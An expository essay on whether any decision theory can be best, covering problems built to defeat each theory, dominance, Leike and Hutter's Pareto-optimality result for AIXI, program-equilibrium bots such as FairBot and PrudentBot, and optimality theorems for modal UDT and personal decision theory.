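Schwarz doubts that anyone has a neutral standard. He considers sorting decision situations by their general type, by the agent's information, or by the facts outside her control, and admits that he cannot justify his preference for the last without begging the question. His doubt is understandable, because several of these standards resemble the theories they favour. EDT evaluates acts by conditional probabilities, and under Erica's standard people face the same problem only if they share those probabilities. CDT holds fixed whatever the agent cannot cause, as does the standard of equal box contents. A follower of FDT supposes that copies and forecasts would change with her own output, and the relative standard similarly changes the copy to match the chooser.

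A better standard would be independent of any theory's way of evaluating acts. Its supporters would have to state it before working out who wins, and keep to it when their own theory loses. It would also have to allow comparisons in ordinary cases like the umbrella example, where nobody doubts that two people can face the same decision.

The reason for comparing theories can also help us choose the standard. Schwarz discusses an engineer who wants to build an agent that gains the most over its lifetime. The engineer has to consider which problems, such as blackmail, her design would attract or avoid, as well as how it would handle them. Someone who has already received a blackmail letter faces a different question because she can no longer avoid receiving it. Someone choosing a theory to teach to a population also has to ask whether other people would adapt to the change.

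The burglars who read the popular guide to hiding jewellery illustrate the difference. A single household that switches to the bookcase wants to know how it will do against burglars who search freezers. Skalse makes this comparison, with the target fixed. The guide's writer knows that burglars will read any new edition, so she wants to know how each piece of advice will do against burglars who have read it. This is the relative standard, and the translation is not arbitrary here because the burglars carry it out themselves.

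## Is every theory dominated, or only beaten somewhere?

If people who face identical boxes face the same problem, every theory is outperformed somewhere. A theory is dominated only if a single rival outperforms it somewhere and never does worse, which is a much stronger condition. Suppose three theories earn (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6) in two problems. The first theory outperforms the third in the first problem, and the second outperforms it in the second problem. Neither dominates the third, because each earns 0 in the other problem, where the third earns 6.

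Skalse argues only that every theory is outperformed on some problem, and does not discuss dominance. His construction can be extended to settle whether every theory is dominated, but the answer depends on which problems are allowed.

### When only conduct in the problem counts

In a narrow set of problems, people who act alike get the same average payoff, whatever theories they follow and whatever they would do in other situations. The umbrella case is one of these problems, and so is Newcomb's problem if the predictor is equally accurate about everyone. DP(XDT) is another, because each box holds the same amount no matter who takes it.

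Suppose XDT permits exactly one box in DP(XDT). Let YDT tell its followers to do whatever a follower of XDT would do, except in DP(XDT), where they take the other box. That box always holds $1,000 more. In every other problem in the set, followers of the two theories act alike and so earn the same:

V(YDT, P) = V(XDT, P) for every P other than DP(XDT)

V(YDT, DP(XDT)) = V(XDT, DP(XDT)) + $1,000

YDT therefore dominates XDT. To do so, it has to prescribe the same acts that XDT's followers perform, rather than the same method of reasoning. Followers of YDT believe that they follow YDT, so applying XDT's method to their own beliefs could lead them to a different and worse act in some other problem.

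YDT also has its own problem, so the same kind of patch produces a theory that dominates YDT. The table shows the first few steps, starting from a theory T0 that takes the open box in each of these problems, as EDT does. Each later theory makes the same choices as the previous one, except in the previous theory's own problem.

| | DP(T0) | DP(T1) | DP(T2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
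| T1 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| T2 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| T3 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

Each theory in the series dominates all the earlier ones. The theory with all the infinitely many patches dominates the whole series, but it can also be patched for its own problem, so no theory is at the top.

Any finite list of theories contains at least one that no other theory on the list dominates, because dominance never runs in a circle. In the same way, any finite list of whole numbers has a largest member, although there is no largest whole number.

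*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes a similar obstacle for predictors. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no computable rule can learn to predict every computable sequence of zeros and ones. Given any such rule, one can build a sequence it never learns by always adding a digit to which the rule gave a probability of one half or less.

A weighted average of all the computable predictors does almost as well as each of them on every sequence. If a predictor loses −log₂ p points whenever it gave probability p to the digit that came up, the average loses at most 3 points more in total than a predictor with a starting weight of 1/8, however long the sequence. But no program can compute this average, so it is not one of those predictors. Similarly, a rule that took the better box in every theory's own problem could not be one of the theories that give definite verdicts.

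### What the argument for dominance assumes

The argument requires XDT to give one definite verdict. If XDT permits either box, YDT beats some ways of following it but only ties with always taking the open box. The argument also covers a theory that requires a particular mixture, if the box-filler uses the threshold rule.

The set of problems must include each theory's own problem, and the comparison must treat people in front of the same boxes as facing the same problem. Under the epistemic standard, a follower of EDT and her rival face different problems in DP(EDT), so the patched theory's only win no longer counts.

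A theory with an exception for a single case must also count as a theory. This assumption matters because the theories philosophers actually defend need not dominate one another. The next table gives average payoffs for three of them, assuming each agent can work out what the other theories permit.

| | Newcomb's problem | DP(EDT) | DP(FDT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | $11,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| EDT | $990,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
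| FDT | $990,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

FDT beats CDT in Newcomb's problem but loses to both CDT and EDT in DP(FDT). EDT loses to both CDT and FDT in DP(EDT), though it beats CDT elsewhere. Each of the three is dominated in the narrow set, but by a patched copy of itself rather than by either of the other two.

### When conduct elsewhere counts too

The set can also include problems that reward people for what they would do in some other problem. A LessWrong post, *How can we compare decision theories?*, uses such a problem to argue that no theory is best everywhere. It begins with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players meet repeatedly. No strategy does as well as possible against both an opponent who always betrays and "Grim", who cooperates until the other player betrays and never cooperates again. The best response to the first opponent is to betray every time, but a strategy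 that opens with betrayal earns less than it could have against Grim.

The post then takes two decision theories, A and B. If they are really different, their followers must act differently in some problem, which the post calls Scenario 1. In Scenario 2, the agent can take either $1,000 or a sealed envelope. The envelope holds $1,000,000 if she would do what B recommends in Scenario 1, and nothing otherwise. A follower of B can collect the million, while a follower of A can get at most $1,000.

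B is not certain to win, because an unusual theory might tell its followers to leave the million behind. A donor who pays people regardless of what they do now avoids this complication. Suppose he gives $5,000 to everyone who would take the box XDT permits in DP(XDT). XDT and its patched rival give different advice only in that problem, and the gift reverses which of them does better. The figures below assume that XDT permits only the open box.

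| | DP(XDT) | Gift for taking XDT's box in DP(XDT) |
|---|---|---|
| XDT | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| YDT | $2,000 | $0 |

YDT no longer dominates XDT. The same method protects any theory T from any rival. If the two ever differ, a donor can reward what T recommends there, and the rival then earns less in at least one problem. If they never differ, they earn the same everywhere. So no theory in this wider set dominates another, and being undominated doesn't set any theory apart from the rest.

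Even "always choose the act with the lowest expected utility" is undominated, because in some possible scenario a donor pays people who would follow it. One commenter on the post proposed a prize for anyone who, during Scenario 1, recited the first, fourth and ninth prime numbers and so on up to the hundredth. Followers of a theory that requires the recitation would win the prize, while followers of hardly any sensible theory would, so no theory without the requirement can dominate one that has it.

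Choosing among T's rivals at random does not dominate T. In economics, Cheng and Börgers (2023) prove in *Dominance and Optimality* that if an option is the only best one in some situation, no other option or random mixture of other options dominates it. This applies to T and any finite list of rivals that each differ from T in at least one problem. If a donor chooses one such problem for each rival and pays only people who would act as T recommends in all of them, T is the only best theory on the list.

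An undominated theory is guaranteed to be best somewhere only under further assumptions. The theory that earned 6 in each of two problems was undominated but not the best in either. Cheng and Börgers show that an undominated option is best in some situation if situations can be blended and their payoffs blend in proportion. For example, the theory that earned 6 is best for someone equally likely to face either problem, since its rivals average 5.

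Other commenters on the LessWrong post objected that the agent in Scenario 1 doesn't know about Scenario 2. They said that if she knew what her choice would be used for, she would take it into account, so her loss comes from ignorance rather than a flaw in her theory. That is a reason not to blame the theory, but it doesn't change the payoffs. As with the mind reader's gift, the donor can also keep judging her by the original problem, in which she expects no reward.

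### Every policy is Pareto optimal

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved a related theorem while studying AIXI, the idealised agent that weighs up every computable environment. They showed that every policy in this setting is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy dominates it. Hutter had proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which seemed to be an advantage, but the later theorem shows that this doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

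In their model, the agent acts at each step, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. A *policy* specifies the next action after each possible history of actions, observations and rewards. Its value in an environment is its expected total reward, with the reward at step t multiplied by a discount factor γ_t.

No policy σ dominates π. If one did, the two would act differently after some history that both could produce, say at step k. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that supplies the observations and rewards of that history before step k, whatever the agent does. If the agent then takes π's action at step k, it gets a reward of 1 at that step and every later one. Otherwise it gets 0 forever. The two policies earn the same before step k, but from then on π earns γ_k + γ_{k+1} + … and σ earns nothing, so σ does worse than π in this environment.

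For example, suppose π always presses the left button, and σ presses the right one after a red light. The environment shows a red light at the first step and then rewards only agents that press left at the second step. With discount factors of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., π earns 1/2 more than σ, which is half of the most any agent could earn.

The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that there are finitely many actions and percepts, and that the discount factors have a finite sum. It also assumes that the set of environments includes every "lower semicomputable" one, meaning roughly that a program can approximate its probabilities from below. Leike and Hutter add that much smaller sets would be enough, because the environment in their proof needs only finitely many states. That environment is computable even if π is not, since it stores only one finite history and one action.

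Unlike the donors, this environment rewards what the agent actually does. The result still resembles the one for the wide set, because a policy's choices can depend only on the history, not on a description of the environment. Two environments can both open with a red light and then reward opposite buttons, and an agent following the policy has to press the same button in both. Changing the policy to do better in one makes it do worse in the other. A follower of YDT, by contrast, knows that she is facing DP(XDT), so she can change her choice there without changing it anywhere else.

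Leike and Hutter conclude that Pareto optimality is not a useful criterion. AIXI is Pareto optimal, but so is a policy of pressing left forever. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists Pareto optimality among AIXI's attractive properties, though it also reports that a badly chosen prior can keep AIXI from learning to act optimally. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) instead bases its case for AIXI on the agent's average reward under one particular prior.

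### Does a patched rule deserve to be called a theory?

A patched rule satisfies the definition of a decision theory, since it takes a description of a problem and says which acts are permitted. Someone might reasonably also expect a theory's success to carry over to new cases, and YDT's does not. If the open box holds $1,001 instead of $1,000, the exception no longer applies, and YDT's followers make the same mistake as XDT's.

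Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, applies this test to EDT. He argues that the money its followers win in Newcomb's problem does not vindicate it, because the success does not generalise. When both boxes are transparent, followers of both EDT and CDT tend to end up poor. He compares decision theorists to scientists testing medicines. A single win of $1,000 would be weak evidence for a theory, just as a single good result would be for a treatment. But he also holds that results should come before principles, so on his approach it is no objection to YDT that its author started from the answer and worked backwards.

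A broader exception can cover infinitely many problems with one rule. Suppose ZDT copies XDT except in two-box problems where the box-filler has consulted XDT. In those problems, it takes the better box, whatever the sums involved. ZDT then dominates both XDT and YDT in the narrow set, but it still loses when the box-filler consults ZDT. Requiring generality would therefore rule out the crudest exceptions without making any theory undominated.

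Requiring simplicity changes more, because some theories are then undominated. Suppose only rules that fit on ten pages count as theories. There are finitely many of them, so at least one is undominated and the endless series stops. But any theory that gives a definite verdict in its own problem still loses there to a very short rival, either "take the closed box" or "take the open box", with some simple instruction added for other problems.

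Under the page limit, only theories that nearly fill their ten pages can be undominated, so the limit does not favour simple theories. Any definite theory with room for the following sentence is dominated by the version that includes it: "In the problem whose boxes depend on the rule above, take the box that it forbids."

A defender of simplicity could instead disregard any rival longer than the theory it dominates. EDT+, which is EDT with an exception for DP(EDT), would then not count against EDT. But a rule's length depends on the language used to write it. Leike and Hutter note that changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, and they see no accepted way to choose one language as the natural one for such comparisons. A single exception also adds only a constant, so EDT+ could be shorter than EDT in a language with that exception built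 in.

Payoffs alone can't distinguish a principled theory from a long lookup table either. Leike and Hutter prove that a lookup table can come arbitrarily close to the value of any policy, including AIXI. The table stores what the policy would do for the first k steps, then repeats one arbitrary action. With discount factors of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a table covering ten steps falls short by less than a thousandth of the maximum possible payoff.

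## What has been proved in formal models?

Skalse counts almost any rule that turns problems into verdicts as a decision theory. Researchers have proved more exact results about two narrower kinds of rule: programs that read each other's code before playing a game, and decision theories written as logical formulas.

### Programs that read each other's code

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between two programs. Each program receives the other's source code, then either cooperates (C) or defects (D). The table shows the payoff to the program that chooses the row.

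| | Opponent plays C | Opponent plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Play C | 2 | 0 |
| Play D | 3 | 1 |

No program does best against every opponent. For any program X, let Y be the opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Since Y defects against X, X gets at most 1. Any other program that defects against Y gets 3.

Y recognises X by its text, so if someone adds a comment line to X's code, Y cooperates with the new program even though it plays exactly as X does. As Barasz and colleagues point out, an opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program's code. A defender of X could therefore call Y unfair in the same way as the mind reader who pays people for following a particular theory.

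Barasz and colleagues say their results echo earlier work by Luca Anderlini (1990) and David Canning (1992), who found that optimality was impossible in games between Turing machines (idealised computers) with access to each other's code.

### Cooperation by proof

Two programs that simulate each other never finish, but a program can instead search for a proof of what its opponent will do. *Provability logic* is a compact notation for reasoning about such searches. The formula □φ means that φ is provable in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent and ¬□⊥ means that it is consistent. Gödel proved that PA can't prove ¬□⊥ unless PA is inconsistent. Löb's theorem is more general: if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

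A stronger system can prove more about PA. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.

FairBot is a program that cooperates with an opponent if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look self-consistent. Let φ be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", and let □φ mean that PA proves φ. By FairBot's definition, PA proves □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem it also proves φ. Both copies find that proof and cooperate. The same result holds for two FairBots written in different programming languages.

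FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot. It cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. The next table gives the row program's payoff in each match.

| | vs CooperateBot | vs DefectBot | vs FairBot | vs PrudentBot |
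|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot has the highest payoff in every column, sometimes tied, so none of these four programs ever outperforms it against these four opponents.

All four are *modal agents*. A modal agent's choice depends only on what is provable about the opponent's choices against it and against simpler modal agents. It therefore treats two programs alike if PA proves that they make the same choice against every opponent, even if their code differs. Y, the opponent in the one-line proof, is not a modal agent, because it treats X differently from a copy of X with one extra comment. Restricting the contest to modal agents removes this simplest way of making X lose.

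### Three obstacles to a best modal agent

PrudentBot still does worse than other modal agents against some opponents. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with an opponent only if PA proves that the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot meets this condition and gets 2, while PrudentBot does not, so both sides defect and PrudentBot gets 1.

Barasz and colleagues state a general version of this result. If two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, there is a modal opponent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. With the payoffs above, the first gets at least 2 from this opponent and the second gets at most 1. Swapping the two agents' roles gives another opponent that favours the second. So no modal agent dominates another that behaves differently, just as no theory dominated another once donors could pay people for their conduct elsewhere.

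JustBot shows that a poor program can look good when optimality is judged only against modal opponents. It cooperates with any opponent that PA proves would cooperate with *FairBot*, so it always makes the same choice as FairBot would. Modal agents must treat the two alike, and none of them can exploit either one by defecting while it cooperates. But a non-modal program could recognise FairBot's exact code, cooperate with FairBot and defect against everything else. FairBot gets 2 against this program. JustBot also cooperates with it, because it would cooperate with FairBot, but gets 0.

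The remaining obstacle concerns how far an agent can reason. WaitFairBot is a family of programs, one for each whole number K. Each cooperates if two conditions hold:

- PA+K proves that the opponent will cooperate with it.
- PA+K is consistent.

The second condition is true, but a system no stronger than PA+K can't prove it. An opponent that searches such a system for a proof that WaitFairBot will cooperate therefore won't find one. Barasz and colleagues claim, with only a sketch of a proof, that no modal agent that defects against DefectBot reaches mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. FairBot and PrudentBot then get a payoff of 1 against WaitFairBot, while CooperateBot gets 2 because PA can prove that it cooperates.

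PrudentBot can't avoid this by searching for proofs in a stronger system, because K can be larger still. It also can't cooperate with everyone, as CooperateBot does, because it would then get 0 against DefectBot.

Barasz and colleagues think PrudentBot is good enough against the modal agents one might expect to meet, and they would not expect TrollBot or JustBot to arise naturally. They leave open whether someone could turn that judgment into a formal standard of optimality that is neither trivial nor impossible to meet.

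### A decision theory as a list of formulas

Some of the same researchers later used provability logic to study single-agent decision problems. They represent a problem as a program that describes the world and can run the agent. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the world program runs the agent once to determine whether the opaque box contains $1,000,000, and again to determine which boxes the agent takes. The agent can't run the world program, since that would start an endless regress, but it can look for proofs about that program.

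In the formal version, an agent, a problem and a theory are each a list of formulas.

- An *agent* with m possible acts is a list A₁, …, Aₘ, where Aᵢ says that the agent takes act i. It must be provable that exactly one of these formulas is true.
- A *decision problem* is a list P₁(a), …, Pₙ(a), where Pⱼ(a) says when an agent whose acts are a gets the j-th best outcome. Again, exactly one must be true.
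- A *modal decision theory* is a list T₁(u), …, Tₘ(u), where Tᵢ(u) says when to take act i in a world whose outcomes are u. Every mention of u must be inside a box.

The last condition formalizes the ban on running the world program. A theory can use "it is provable that taking act 1 leads to the best outcome", but it can't use the outcome directly.

To apply a theory T to a problem P, we need an agent A whose acts are the ones T recommends in the world that results from A facing P:

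A ↔ T(P(A))

This definition is circular, but a theorem about provability logic guarantees a solution because the outcomes appear in T only inside boxes. The solution is unique in the sense that PA proves any two solutions equivalent. Every modal theory therefore gives a definite verdict in every such problem, which the informal argument about DP(XDT) had to assume without proof.

### Fairness as a formula

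A problem is *extensional* if two agents that take the same act get the same outcome, whatever formulas describe them. It is *provably* extensional if provability logic proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

This formula means that if agents a and b act alike, they get the same outcome in P. A problem always satisfies it if the agent's acts appear only outside modal boxes (□). Newcomb's problem satisfies it when the predictor runs the agent, because the formulas then reduce to "the agent gets $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes two".

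Some problems fail because two agents can act the same way even when a given formal system can prove this about only one of them. Suppose one agent always presses the left button, and another presses left if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent and right otherwise. PA is consistent, so both press left, but PA can prove this only about the first agent. A problem that rewards an agent when PA proves that it presses left therefore rewards only the first.

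### Every modal theory has a losing problem

For any modal theory T, there is a provably extensional problem in which T gets less than a very simple rival. This problem, called T's "evil" problem, formalizes drnickbone's informal argument. It needs at least two acts and two outcomes, which here are $2,000 and $1,000.

The first step is to define a comparison F between two agents, a and b. Agent a gets $2,000 if it acts differently from b and $1,000 if it acts the same way:

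F₁(a, b) = "a and b act differently"

F₂(a, b) = "a and b act alike"

Next, let B be the agent that T recommends in a world where B itself plays both parts:

B ↔ T(F(B, B))

The theorem about circular definitions guarantees that such a B exists. The evil problem keeps this B fixed and lets any agent take the other part:

P(a) = F(a, B)

By this definition, P(B) is the same as F(B, B), so the equation for B becomes B ↔ T(P(B)). This is the condition for B to be what T does in P. An agent following T therefore acts as B does and gets $1,000. The rival can be a theory that always takes one fixed act, chosen to differ from B's, and it gets $2,000.

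The problem is provably extensional because B is fixed and the acts of the agent facing it appear only outside boxes. Any two agents that act alike therefore get the same amount. The formal test compares different agents in the same problem, as Skalse does, so it doesn't answer the objection a defender of FDT can raise against DP(FDT).

The theorem covers only theories that modal formulas can express. It therefore excludes theories that randomise, for instance, so mixed choices still require an argument like the one about the box-filler's threshold rule.

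### Updateless decision theory and its optimality theorem

The same framework also contains a positive theorem about updateless decision theory (UDT). *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes two ideas behind UDT. The first is that an agent chooses a *policy*, which assigns an act to every possible observation, instead of choosing the best act after making an observation. Such an agent can deter a blackmailer with a policy of refusing, as the follower of FDT did. The second, which UDT shares with FDT, is to evaluate a choice by supposing a different output from the agent's decision algorithm.

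Soares and Fallenstein, like Yudkowsky and Soares, have no fully satisfactory account of that supposition, and modal UDT replaces it with a search for proofs. It considers the outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, goes through the acts in order. If it can prove "if I take this act, I get this outcome", it takes that act and stops. If it never finds a proof, it takes the first act. (No computer could carry out this search in full, since it covers proofs of every length, but the formulas define its result.)

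The theorem is that for every provably extensional problem, some version of modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get. The versions differ only in the axioms they add to PA.

Part of the proof is simple. In an extensional problem, each act i leads to a fixed outcome f(i), though PA may be unable to prove which one. If we add true axioms stating what every act leads to, UDT can prove that the best act leads to the best outcome. It can't stop earlier at a proof that some act leads to a better outcome, because it would then take that act and get that outcome, and no act leads to one better than the best. So it takes an act that leads to the best outcome.

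These axioms look like a list of answers written for one problem. A later simplification replaces them with consistency axioms, which don't refer to any particular problem. For every modal formula without free variables, some system PA+n proves either the formula or its negation. Since an extensional problem has only finitely many acts, one large enough n is enough to prove what each act leads to. The version of UDT that searches for proofs in PA+n then performs optimally, and so does every version with a larger n.

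### Why the two theorems agree

Two theorems have been proved: every modal theory loses in some fair problem, and modal UDT can perform optimally in every fair problem. Both can be true because the losing problem in the first theorem is chosen to suit the theory, while the version of modal UDT in the second is chosen to suit the problem.

- Evil problems: for every theory T, there is a problem P in which T loses.
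- Optimality: for every problem P, there is a number n such that UDT with PA+n does as well as possible in P.

The number n can depend on the problem. Each choice of n gives a separate decision theory with its own evil problem, so the optimality theorem doesn't produce a single theory that wins on every problem.

In a two-act version of the evil problem for UDT with plain PA, UDT first looks for a proof that act 1 brings $2,000. UDT's act always matches B's, so PA proves that UDT can't get $2,000. PA could prove "if UDT takes act 1, it gets $2,000" only by proving that UDT doesn't take act 1. But if UDT found a proof of that conditional, it would take act 1, and PA would have proved something false. The search for a proof that act 2 brings $2,000 fails for the same reason. UDT then proves that act 1 brings $1,000 and takes act 1.

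PA can't prove that this happens, because it would have to prove that certain proofs don't exist, but PA+2 can. UDT with PA+2 therefore proves that B takes act 1 and that act 2 brings $2,000, so it takes act 2. In its own evil problem, however, UDT with PA+2 takes act 1 and gets $1,000, while UDT with PA+4 takes act 2.

| | Evil problem for PA version | Evil problem for PA+2 version | Evil problem for PA+4 version |
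|---|---|---|---|
| UDT with PA | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| UDT with PA+2 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| UDT with PA+4 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

The table shows the same stepwise pattern as the series of patched theories T0, T1 and T2. Someone had to write an exception into those theories for each losing case, but in the table a general axiom about consistency solves the earlier cases without mentioning them. This answers part of the complaint that a patched theory's success doesn't carry over to new problems.

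One way to try to end the series is to let UDT use all the consistency axioms at once. This version would perform optimally in every provably extensional problem in the original framework, but it is not itself a modal theory, because a modal formula can include only finitely many axioms. A richer framework that can express this version's searches can also express its evil problem.

Another form of the optimality theorem compares UDT with a particular rival. In a provably extensional problem, UDT does at least as well as the rival if UDT can prove from its axioms which act the rival takes and what the rival gets. One researcher defended UDT with this kind of result, arguing that a rival that wins by working out what UDT does has reasoned for longer or has information UDT lacks, so its win doesn't show that it is wiser. But the winner in an evil problem may be a theory that always takes act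 2. That theory uses no information about UDT, and its win depends on someone having picked the right fixed act for that problem.

### When the world predicts the agent instead of running it

The optimality theorem covers worlds that run the agent and respond to its act. It does not hold for worlds that search for a proof of what the agent will do, as the agents in the prisoner's dilemma did.

In one button problem, an agent wins a prize if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the agent presses the left button. In a second, the agent wins if PA proves that the agent presses the right button. The theory "always press left" wins the first and "always press right" wins the second, but no modal theory wins both, so no modal theory does best on every problem.

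To see why, suppose T wins both. PA then proves that T presses left in the first problem and right in the second. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so every boxed statement in T would be true whichever problem T was facing, and T would press the same button in both. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if PA is inconsistent, T presses the same button in both. But PA also proves that T presses different buttons. PA therefore proves its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

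This one pair of problems works against all modal theories, whereas an evil problem has to be built for the theory it defeats. But the proof depends heavily on how little information a modal theory has about the problem. A program that reads the problem's description and presses left in the first and right in the second wins both prizes, because its behavior is easy to prove in PA. A modal theory can't do this, since its only information about the problem comes from statements about what is provable.

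The problems are also not extensional, meaning that the outcome depends on more than what the agent does. An agent that always presses left wins the first prize, but an agent that presses left only if PA is consistent doesn't, even though it also presses left. Anyone who accepts the formal definition of fairness can exclude both problems for this reason, but must then also exclude a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the opaque box only after proving that the agent will take one box.

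Having UDT use a stronger proof system for each successive search doesn't remove the difficulty. In ordinary modal UDT, proofs in a later search can't assume that the earlier searches used a consistent system, so the later search may be unable to prove that the earlier ones failed. *Escalating* modal UDT uses PA+1 for its first search, PA+2 for its second, and so on, so that proofs in each search can use the fact that the earlier searches failed. The researchers found that even a predictor using a much stronger system, such as PA+100, can't always foresee what an escalating agent will do after a few searches. Where it can, the agent may still do worse than one that always takes the same act.

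For example, suppose act β always pays $5. Act α pays $10, unless PA+100 proves that the agent will take β, in which case α pays nothing. An agent that always takes α gets $10, because PA+100 doesn't prove the falsehood that it will take β.

The escalating agent first looks for a proof in PA+1 that α would bring $10, and this search fails. If it found a proof, it would take α, and PA+1 could prove that it does. PA+1 would then prove that α brings $10, and therefore that PA+100 doesn't prove the agent takes β. But an inconsistent system proves everything, including that the agent takes β, so PA+1 would have proved that PA+100 is consistent, which it can't do.

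In the next two searches, the agent looks for proofs that β brings $10 and that α brings $5. Both searches also fail, because the agent would act on any such proof and make its conclusion false. In the fourth search, the agent proves that β brings $5, so it takes β. PA+100 can prove that the agent takes β. The agent gets $5 less than one that always takes α.

An agent that used PA+101 from its first search could prove that PA+100 is consistent. It would take α and get the $10, but if the predictor also used PA+101, the agent would get $5.

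## Is there a best theory for a limited set of problems, or on average?

A theory that loses in a problem built to defeat it might still be the best one for the problems people expect to face. Its defender can compare theories over a smaller set of problems, or weight each problem and compare average payoffs. One theory does perform best for some sets and some weights, but that is a weaker result than never being outperformed.

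### A theorem for one set of problems

Sjölander measures a decision theory d by E(U(d)), the average payoff if a policy-maker got a whole population to follow it.

In Sjölander's framework, followers of EDT and CDT use population averages. Followers of EDT consider how people who do an act fare on average, and followers of CDT consider how everyone would fare on average if an intervention made them all do it. Sjölander proposes a third theory, *personal decision theory* (PDT), under which each agent should choose the act a that maximises her expected value of U(a, ε), her own payoff from doing a. Here ε represents the agent by fully specifying the factors that his model leaves unexplained, such as her genes and tastes.

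His results rest on two assumptions.

- *Correct models*: followers of each theory are right about the expected payoffs that the theory tells them to consult.
- *No direct effect*: a theory affects the payoff only through the act it leads to. (This is the condition U(a, d) = U(a), which can also serve as a definition of fairness.)

Under these assumptions, Sjölander's Theorem 2 states that CDT does at least as well as any theory that leads everyone to the same act. EDT is such a theory, because its followers all consult the same correct averages. Theorem 3 states that PDT does at least as well as every theory, including those that lead different people to different acts.

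Theorem 3 holds because, if theories have no direct effect, an agent who follows d and does act a gets U(a, ε). A follower of PDT with a correct model picks the act for which U(a, ε) is largest, so she could not have got more by following another theory. This is true of every agent and therefore of the average.

Suppose 60 percent of people are better off smoking and 40 percent are better off abstaining. Each gets a payoff of 1 from the act that suits them and 0 from the other. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes and the average payoff is 0.6. If everyone follows PDT, each person does what suits them and the average is 1.

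The assumption of correct models is much more demanding for PDT than for CDT. Because ε and the act together determine the payoff, an agent with a correct model knows exactly what payoff each act would have. In the umbrella example, a follower of PDT would have to know whether it will rain. She would take the umbrella on wet days and leave it on dry ones, for an average of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7, while a follower of CDT who knows only the 60 percent chance of rain always takes it and gets 5. The difference of 2 is the value of a perfect weather forecast, and a follower of CDT with the same forecast would also get 7. Theorem 3 therefore identifies a theory that nothing outperforms in a large set of problems, but only for agents who already know which of their acts has the highest payoff.

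### Why the theorem survives PDT's own problem

PDT is a decision theory, so Skalse's method produces a case, DP(PDT), in which PDT loses. The closed box is empty if PDT permits taking it and holds $2,000 otherwise. The box's contents don't depend on which theory the chooser follows, so the assumption of no direct effect holds. If the assumption of correct models also held, Theorem 3 would be false, because a rival can get $1,000 more than a follower of PDT.

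But no follower of PDT can have a correct model in DP(PDT). Suppose the box-filler applies PDT to the model the follower actually has. For that model to be correct, one of two cases would have to hold.

- The box is full and she is certain of it. She values the closed box at $2,000, so PDT permits only that box. The box-filler must then have left it empty.
- The box is empty and she is certain of it. She values the closed box at nothing, so PDT permits only the open one. The box-filler must then have put $2,000 in the closed box.

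Both cases lead to a contradiction. A follower who is unsure what the box holds doesn't have a correct model either, because a correct model assigns probability 1 to the true contents. So the assumption fails whatever she believes, and Theorem 3 doesn't apply to the problem.

The theorem does apply to some cases where other theories lose. In DP(FDT), the closed box is full because FDT forbids taking it. A follower of PDT can know this without changing what FDT forbids, so she takes the $2,000.

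CDT has the same difficulty in DP(CDT) as PDT has in DP(PDT), and EDT, as Sjölander defines it, has it in DP(EDT). He reads E(U | A = a) as the average payoff of the people who do a. If some people take the closed box in DP(EDT), their average payoff is whatever the box holds. A follower of EDT who knew that average would take the box if it was full and leave it if it was empty. But the box is empty if the follower takes it and full if the follower leaves it.

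A defender of PDT therefore doesn't have to call DP(PDT) unfair. She can say that PDT is best wherever its followers have correct models, and that nobody can have a correct model in DP(PDT). This doesn't help a follower who has to take one of the two boxes.

### Newcomb's problem under the same measure

Theorem 3 also lapses in Newcomb's problem if the theory an agent follows can influence the forecast. PDT and CDT both recommend two boxes there, and EDT recommends one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let x be the small sum and z the large one. The average payoff if everyone follows d is

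E(U(d)) = x × (chance of taking two boxes) + z × (1 − chance that the predictor forecasts two boxes).

Let Δ be the amount by which the chance of a two-box forecast rises if everyone follows CDT instead of EDT. CDT's followers gain x from the extra box and lose an average of z × Δ because the opaque box is full less often. Sjölander concludes that CDT beats EDT if Δ is below x/z. With the usual sums of $1,000 for x and $1,000,000 for z, the threshold is 0.001. If the switch to CDT raises the chance of a two-box forecast by one percentage point, EDT's followers get $9,000 more on average.

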